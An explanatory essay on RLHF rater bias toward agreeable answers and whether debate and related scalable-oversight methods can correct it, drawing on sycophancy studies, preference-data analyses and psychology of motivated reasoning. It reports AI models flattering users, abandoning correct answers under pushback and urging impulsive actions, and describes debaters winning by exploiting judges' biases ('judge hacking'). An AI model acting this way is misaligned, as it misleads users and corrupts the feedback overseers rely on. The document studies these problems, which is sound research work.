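# Can AI debate and related oversight methods correct human raters' bias against unwelcome answers?

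## Why a rater may reject a correct answer, and what oversight methods try to do about it

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score answers that a model has written, or choose the better of two, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they preferred. RLHF depends on these raters preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, which they don't always do. A rater may reject a correct answer because it contradicts the rater's beliefs, criticizes the rater's work or brings bad news. Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge AI answers. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers designed these methods mainly for answers that are too difficult for a person to check. Whether they also help with answers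 a person would rather not hear is a separate question.

Suppose a rater wants to open a café with $60,000 of savings. The rater's plan shows monthly costs of $8,000 and revenue of $4,000, and the rater asks a chatbot whether the money will last the first year. The chatbot gives two answers. In the first, it points out that the plan includes an assistant but leaves out the assistant's wages, about $2,500 a month, and that with those wages the savings will run out in the tenth month. In the second, it praises the plan as careful and predicts that the café will end the year with $12,000 left. The rater picks the second answer, although the first is correct.

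The correct answer here is unwelcome, meaning that the rater would prefer it to be false or that it contradicts what the rater believes. Approval bias is a rater's tendency to rate an answer higher because it is agreeable, whether or not it is correct. Sycophancy is the corresponding fault in a model, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Agreeable answers are often right. If the plan had included the wages and still balanced, praise would have been accurate and approval bias would have done no harm.

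### How a choice becomes training signal

RLHF has three stages (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated examples of prompts and responses. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a preference model (often called a reward model) to predict which answer a rater would choose. The preference model gives each answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

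The usual formula for the second stage is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 choose the pleasant answer about the café. The scores that best fit those choices put the pleasant answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The 40 raters who noticed the missing wages make the gap smaller, but they do not change its direction. Nor does the data show why anyone chose as they did. A preference label, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress, records a comparison that somebody made in particular circumstances and does not measure quality directly.

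Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the last stage affects such a gap. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes toward high scores. If a model at first writes each of the two café answers half the time, the pleasant answer's share rises to 60 percent at β = 1, matching the raters' preference, and to 88 percent at β = 5. Real training only approximates the formula, but the example shows how a slight preference across many separate judgments can become a strong tendency in a model.

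Collecting more ratings tends to cancel out raters' random mistakes, but not a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters working under stress, and it applies equally to a shared preference for agreeable answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), this bias is localised to certain kinds of cases in real preference data and varies across datasets.

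OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which approval probably shaped a released model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably contributed to the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable responses. The small group of users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it.

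### Cannot check, does not believe, does not like

The café rater's choice has at least three possible explanations.

The rater may be unable to check the answer. A person who has never drawn up a cash-flow forecast may not know whether wages belong in the monthly costs, or where in the plan to look for them. If two answers both sound confident and the rater can't tell which is right, they may well go by tone. The gap between what raters know and what they need to know to check an answer is much wider in harder fields. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point to the pace, scale and opacity of modern AI systems' actions, and note that systems able to solve expert-level problems still fail in unintuitive ways.

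A rater may also reject a correct answer because of a mistaken belief. For example, a rater who is sure that the $8,000 already includes the wages may understand the answer and still conclude that the chatbot has misread the plan. This rater rejects the answer honestly and thinks it is the right thing to do, since raters should mark down answers that contain errors.

A rater may also reject a correct answer because they dislike it. For example, the answer may point out a gap in the rater's business plan after they have resigned from a job, told their family and put down a deposit on premises. The gap is easy to see, and the rater had no firm view about the wages beforehand, but they reject the answer because they want the plan to be sound. Raters of any skill level can have such a wish, even with no prior belief on the point.

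Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between two reasons for the bias. A rater may favour a response because it feels supportive or saves the user's face, even when the rater does not share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user and prefer the answer that matches it, which they call self-agreement. They conjecture that if self-agreement accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in the café case. An outside rater with no café would not share the user's wish, and probably not the belief, but might still want to be kind.

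These reasons call for different remedies, and a method can fully overcome one obstacle without affecting the others. A rater who cannot check the answer needs someone to point out the right line of the plan. That does little for a rater who has read the line and is convinced it means something else. This rater needs evidence about what the $8,000 covers. A rater who wants the answer to be false may explain away further evidence too.

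Observers can't easily tell why a rater rejected a correct answer. Paying raters for accurate verdicts would only partly reveal the reason. A bonus might change the verdict of a rater who was merely indulging a preference, but not that of one who lacks the knowledge or sincerely disagrees. But a rater's wishes can also shape what they believe, and such a rater would try in good faith to earn the bonus and still choose wrongly.

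Writing on oversight has tended not to distinguish between a rater's belief that an answer is wrong and a rater's dislike of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate as a way of training AI, raises one worry under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", but the text beneath it discusses belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of by its logic. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists reasons for wrong human answers, including missing knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through, both of which can leave a rater unable to check an answer. Contrary belief and dislike would both fall under another entry, "cognitive and ethical biases".

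### What the methods try to do

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define the problem as giving accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skills and time. The hope is that AI systems can help, so that supervision keeps up as the systems improve. In these methods, the judge is the person or AI model that gives the verdict. The definition covers judges who cannot check an answer, but not judges who would rather not know it.

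A critique is a text in which a model points out flaws in an answer to the judge. Irving and colleagues motivate the idea by noting that people can do some tasks themselves and can judge others they could not do, but that some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to detect without help. The hope is that recognising a flaw takes less skill than finding it. For the café rater, the model critiquing the pleasant answer need only point out that the monthly total leaves out the assistant's wages, which the rater can verify in a minute.

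Critiques can also be flawed, so they may need critiques of their own. Debate extends this process by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack each other's case, after which a judge picks an answer. The method relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a system trained to win debates does best by defending the truth.

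Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use consultancy to simulate the supervision that RLHF provides. If debate helps because debaters expose weak points in each other's arguments, judges should do better with it than with consultancy, where they have to find the weak points themselves. In many experiments on both protocols, the AI systems can see evidence, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. This information asymmetry simulates the greater knowledge of an advanced system.

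Other proposals change the judges or the AI systems' incentives. Panels combine the verdicts of several judges in the hope that they do not all make the same mistake. Joint-inquiry protocols reward AI systems for finding the truth together instead of for winning a judge's approval.

But when the reward comes from a human verdict, the method depends on that person's willingness to respond to good reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes two imagined judges. The first is biased but willing to adjust once somebody reveals the bias, and debate could lead that judge to unbiased verdicts. The second accepts misleading evidence for a favoured view and rejects arguments against it, so a debater's best strategy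 may be to win with convincing but wrong arguments. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. For example, a skilled debater defending the pleasant answer about the café might talk about how much courage the plan has taken and never mention the wages.

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, asked whether human judges would keep getting some kinds of question wrong however often they were corrected. Buhl and colleagues' argument for the safety of a system trained by debate assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. They limit the system to questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out cases like the café.

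### Correction and reversal

A judge who gives the right verdict after a debate may have known the answer all along. Carro and colleagues therefore ask judges for an answer both before and after the debate, and arrange for about half of them to start from a correct general belief and half from a mistaken one. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong judges who are right after a protocol, and the reversal rate is the share of initially right judges who are wrong after it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, call these changes beneficial and harmful updates. Researchers sometimes report them as shares of all judges, which makes both figures smaller.

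If a is the share of judges who are right at the start, c the correction rate and v the reversal rate, then

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)c

and very different protocols can produce the same result. Suppose 40 judges in 100 begin with the right answer. A protocol with a correction rate of 40 percent and a reversal rate of 10 percent corrects 24 judges and misleads 4, so 60 end up right. Now imagine a protocol so forceful that every judge switches sides. All 60 who were wrong become right, all 40 who were right become wrong, and accuracy again rises from 40 to 60 percent. Even judges who tossed a coin after reading would reach 50. When most judges start out wrong, almost any disturbance looks like an improvement, and only the reversal rate gives it away.

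Unwelcome answers are sometimes wrong. If an experiment includes only cases in which they are correct, a method that made judges accept every unwelcome answer would score perfectly, and a model trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to find fault with sound plans. The experiment therefore also needs sound plans paired with answers that invent a fault, so that researchers can see when judges give in too easily and reverse a correct verdict.

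Researchers need to test whether a method corrects judges who want the right answer to be false, without talking a similar share of other judges out of right answers. They also need to test whether it does this better than a lone adviser or a plain rating. Both tests require measuring what judges want as well as what they believe, because a record of prior beliefs can't show that a judge's wishes influenced the verdict. Since the verdicts become training data, any gain also has to last when a model trains on thousands of them and learns to do whatever wins.

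## What preference data shows about raters and agreeable answers

Several datasets of human ratings are public, so researchers can check how often raters favour agreeable answers. The first systematic evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which a team at the AI company Anthropic first released in 2023. The team tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the team then examined that feedback.

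### How often raters choose the more agreeable answer

The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ got the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they did not differ. A regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

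P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into parts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices held out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

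An answer that agreed with the user therefore won at most about 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer. But the regression averages over all kinds of prompts, including those where the user was right. It also depends on GPT-4's ratings of which answer was more truthful.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in hh-rlhf and two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and its creators designed it to study people with diverse values. A language model graded whether each user's claim was valid and rated how far each answer agreed with it on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its grades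 matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

| Result | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures do not control for other qualities, so raters may have chosen some of the agreeable answers because they were also clearer or more complete.

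The gap also depends on whether the user's claim deserved agreement:

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters strongly favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid, but only slightly when it was an invalid moral claim. Much of the agreement effect in the earlier regression may therefore reflect raters rewarding answers that correctly agreed with the user. Even so, a model trained mostly on users who are right could learn that agreement earns reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

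Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most harm. Visitors to the site vote on answers to their own questions, whereas crowdworkers for hh-rlhf were asked to choose as if they had written the request. The result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote. The effect of stakes also fits, since the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena as the user's claim became more consequential, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. However, the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, and nobody has yet varied only whether the rater wrote the prompt.

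### Corrections against convincing errors

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose a false answer over a true one. They collected 266 common misconceptions, for example that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply. The first was a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The second corrected the user and explained why. The third agreed with the user. To make this reply as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

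The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence of approval bias, because a bare correction gives the reader no reason to believe it. In the fairer comparison, with the explained correction, the truthful reply usually scored higher, but the sycophantic reply still beat it 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The team measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true.

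Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a truthful one that included an explanation. They tended to choose the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that non-expert ratings alone may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and few people care much what colour the sun is. Their mistakes therefore mainly show how people choose when they cannot check a persuasive falsehood. Some may have shared the misconception, since many of the 266 are widespread, but the experiment did not record their prior beliefs. It also did not test people who wanted the false reply to be true.

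### Advice about one's own conduct

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy has measured how models behave without evaluating how people perceive that behaviour. The largest study to evaluate those perceptions, and the one closest to the café case, is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. It concerns personal conflicts and reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

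In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or critical.

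In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming adviser more, and in the two experiments that reported it, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to that adviser. The affirming replies also made people more certain that they had been right, by about 25% in the live conversations, and less willing to apologise or make amends. In messages to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

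Participants often described the affirming models as objective, fair or honest. If they meant it, they were not knowingly choosing comfort over accuracy, and asking them to rate only accuracy might not have changed their ratings much. People tend to discount unwelcome evidence, and can do so without noticing.

However, the experiments do not separate what people wished from what they believed. Someone who recalls a quarrel usually has an opinion about who was at fault as well as a preferred answer, and an affirming reply fits both. The live conversations also had no independent verdict on who had been right, so some participants may have correctly rejected unfair criticism. The difference in rated quality was smaller in the live conversations (0.46 on a seven-point scale) than in the imagined disputes (0.64 and 0.90). A personal stake therefore did not visibly enlarge the effect, although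 the two settings also differed in other ways. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and an RLHF rater who sees criticism and praise side by side might choose differently.

### How a small preference grows in training

The Bradley–Terry formula, P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), also shows how a rater's liking for agreeable answers combines with the ability to recognise correct ones. Suppose A is the correct but unwelcome answer about the café and B is the pleasant, wrong one. For a rater who can check the plan, correctness adds 1.0 to A's score and agreeableness adds 0.4 to B's. The difference is 0.6, so A wins σ(0.6), or 65%, of comparisons. For a rater who can barely check the plan, correctness adds only 0.2, so the difference is −0.2 and A wins 45%. Training on the second rater's choices therefore favours the wrong answer, even though both raters like agreeable answers equally.

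The numbers are only illustrative. The six-point effect that Sharma and colleagues measured corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24 for agreeableness, not 0.4. The pleasant answer would still win whenever correctness added less than that.

The example suggests that help with checking could reverse the outcome without reducing approval bias. If someone points out the missing wages and the value of correctness rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the rater prefers the right answer. But this assumes that the rater weighs the new evidence fairly. If the rater explains it away, the value of correctness might rise only to 0.3, and the rater would still prefer the pleasant answer.

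Training then widens the lead of whichever answer scores higher. Suppose again that a model at first gives each café answer half the time, and that β is the strength of the training pressure in the idealised case of Shapira and colleagues. With the first rater's scores, the correct answer's share rises to 65% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 5. With the second rater's scores, it falls to 45% at β = 1, 27% at β = 5 and 12% at β = 10.

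Real models can write many agreeing and many correcting answers to one prompt. For that case, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If a model almost always corrects a certain mistake, p is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so under strong pressure, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

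Scores can favour correction even when most raters prefer the agreeable answer in most pairs, because a few firm rejections of flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds across pairs. Suppose the agreeable answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The log-odds are about +0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, which average to −0.11, so the scores favour correction overall.

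Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's own. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsing replies had scored higher but decreased on the rest, where the same optimisation made the model more truthful.

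Sharma and colleagues had found a similar mixture at Anthropic. Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the preference model's scores to pick the best of up to 32 answers, repeated mistakes became rarer. They also used this method to choose among 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an idealised scorer always ranked truthful answers first.

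Developers could subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For the rater who can barely check the café plan, it would be 0.2, the same as the pleasant answer's lead, and the trained model would keep giving each answer half the time. But to apply the penalty, developers must already know that the user's belief is false, which is feasible for trivia questions with an answer key but much harder for business plans.

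### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 shows that users' approval can affect the decision to release a model as well as its training. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Before launch, automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, as did a small trial with users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users and later described this as "the wrong call".

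Users' clicks had helped train the model, and a trial that also relied on users' reactions then helped to approve it. If users like flattery, such a trial will tend to confirm the training mistake instead of catching it. OpenAI has not isolated how much the clicks contributed, and called its explanation an early assessment. It noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so discarding the clicks would also have lost useful information. After withdrawing the model, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

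### How much of the sycophancy comes from ratings

Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They tested every copy for three behaviors: abandoning correct answers when users object, echoing users' opinions, and protecting users' self-image when giving advice. After fine-tuning on example responses, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

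Fine-tuning on examples had the clearest effect on personal advice, where scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. It had the opposite effect on the test with objections, where all three models resisted the objections better afterwards. The evidence on earlier training stages conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in models fresh from pretraining did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

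These results limit how much sycophancy one can attribute to preference training, but they do not show that raters are unbiased. The three models were trained on preferences with methods that adjust the model directly on pairs of answers, without the separate preference model used in standard RLHF. Developers also often have existing models write fine-tuning examples, which can carry earlier raters' preferences. And preference training can remove faults as well as introduce them, so if it leaves sycophancy about where it was, the preferences at least failed to correct it. Sharma and colleagues argue that if a preference model strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have trained it out, which it did not.

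### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues also measured 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models affirmed that person's conduct in 51% of cases. Developers have since replaced most of these models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a later test of 14 models, in which inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a profile of the user appeared directly before the question.

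Developers now test their models for sycophancy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning answers that discourage the user too much. A model that finds fault with every plan would score well on a test of flattery and still give bad advice. Better scores also do not show that raters now accept unwelcome answers more readily, since developers can reduce sycophancy in other ways, such as fine-tuning on synthetic examples of a model disagreeing with a mistaken user.

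## How people weigh arguments for something they do not want to accept

Pointing out the missing wages helps the café rater only if the rater gives the point fair weight. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people treat evidence against their own position. Most of their experiments concern political opinions, which people tend both to believe and to want to be right.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

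Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people accept evidence for their view at face value but examine contrary evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, they saw the result first, then a description of the method with criticisms and replies. The two studies used different methods, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

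Both camps found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe an online replication from 2014 with 118 people, which produced the same pattern:

| How convincing (−8 to 8) | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
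| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

This pattern is called biased assimilation, and some of it may be reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist would suspect a report of a perpetual motion machine. The students were chosen for their strong views, so they probably both reasoned this way and wanted their side to win. The experiment therefore can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

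Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked participants to read arguments about affirmative action or gun control and to be even-handed. Participants still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments and wrote down more thoughts about them, mostly objections. Taber and Lodge call this disconfirmation bias. Asking a rater to read an unwelcome answer more carefully may therefore do little good, since the rater may spend the extra time looking for reasons to reject it.

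Extra detail may supply those reasons. In 1979, supporters of the death penalty who saw only the result of the study against deterrence reported moving 0.7 points toward opposition. After reading its method and the criticisms, they reported having moved 0.7 points toward support. Opponents who read the study in favour of deterrence showed a similar reversal. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither camp in the 2014 replication reported the initial move toward the unwelcome result.

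In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) found that people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. They measured people's beliefs about eight claims, then had them rate arguments of the kind that appear on social media. Some arguments gave evidence that strongly supported the conclusion, and others did not. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) likewise found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

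But the participants also considered the quality of the arguments. In a replication listed in FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, people again preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, but rated inconsistent arguments and appeals to authority below good ones. An earlier analysis in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) suggested that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad, although a different statistical model of the same data did not show this. A rater with strong opinions may notice that an argument is good and still rate it lower because of its conclusion.

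### Good and bad news about oneself

The café rater is getting bad news about their own plan, not defending a political opinion, so a closer parallel is economists' research on how people react to feedback about themselves.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked participants by intelligence or by how attractive others found them. Participants estimated their own rank, then learned several times whether they ranked above or below another member of their group. Researchers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far each comparison should shift an estimate. Participants followed the rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they took too little account of the strength of the evidence, revised their estimates much less predictably and became averse to learning more. The direction of the evidence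 made no difference in a neutral version of the task, where participants had no reason to prefer one result.

The neutral version makes this experiment better evidence of how wishes affect reasoning than the death penalty experiment. If participants had only found the calculation hard, they should have struggled equally with good, bad and neutral news.

Later work did not always find the effect. The economist Coutts compared how people updated their beliefs about their own qualities, about outcomes that affected their earnings, and about events in which they had no stake. In all three cases, people gave more weight to evidence in one direction than in the other, and Coutts found no difference between the neutral events and those with good or bad news. A lopsided reaction to evidence therefore does not by itself show that a wish caused it. An experiment on unwelcome AI answers would need a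 similar comparison, for example between people judging their own café plan and people judging a stranger's.

### Whether unwelcome evidence backfires

Lord and colleagues also found that, after reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had come to favour it more, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had come to oppose it more, by 1.7 points. This result is more worrying, because if contrary evidence regularly strengthened the belief it contradicted (a backfire effect), a debater who argued well for an unwelcome answer would push the judge further away from it.

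The evidence for backfire has held up poorly. One problem is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on the death penalty when they asked people how their attitudes had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after the reading has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people occasionally move from a moderate to a more extreme position after mixed evidence.

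The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning people to read different numbers of reports for and against deterrence. Both groups moved toward the unwelcome conclusion. Liberals, who mostly opposed the death penalty, believed more strongly that it deters crime, by about 0.30 points on a seven-point scale for each report in favour. Conservatives, who mostly supported it, believed this less strongly, by about 0.50 points for each report against. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by almost nothing among liberals and 0.26 points among conservatives. Guess and Coppock found no reliable backfire in two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage.

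People can therefore call a study unconvincing and still be influenced by it. This matters for RLHF because rating an answer is more like rating the quality of a study than reporting what one now believes. A rater might mark down the unwelcome answer about the wages and later add the wages to the budget anyway, but the training data would include only the low mark. Asking a judge which answer is correct might capture more of what the judge has learned than asking which is better, though these experiments did not compare the two questions.

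Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies found that attempts to correct science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They disagree partly over whether to combine two measures: how far a correction reduces a false belief and how much of the belief remains afterwards. A correction can reduce a belief substantially and still leave much of it in place. In their reply (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend combining the measures, with a statistical adjustment. For conspiracy theories, Dolan reports a separate meta-analysis in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026), which found that fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief.

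### Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a demanding test because some psychologists think believers want them to be true. On this view, the theories satisfy a need for certainty, for control or to feel special, so facts should have little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because they used general arguments that did not address each believer's own reasons.

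Their participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found persuasive, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave this description to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to argue against the theory. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers contacted participants from that study again after ten days and after two months, the reduction had not faded.

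These figures come from the original article, which *Science* marked with an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

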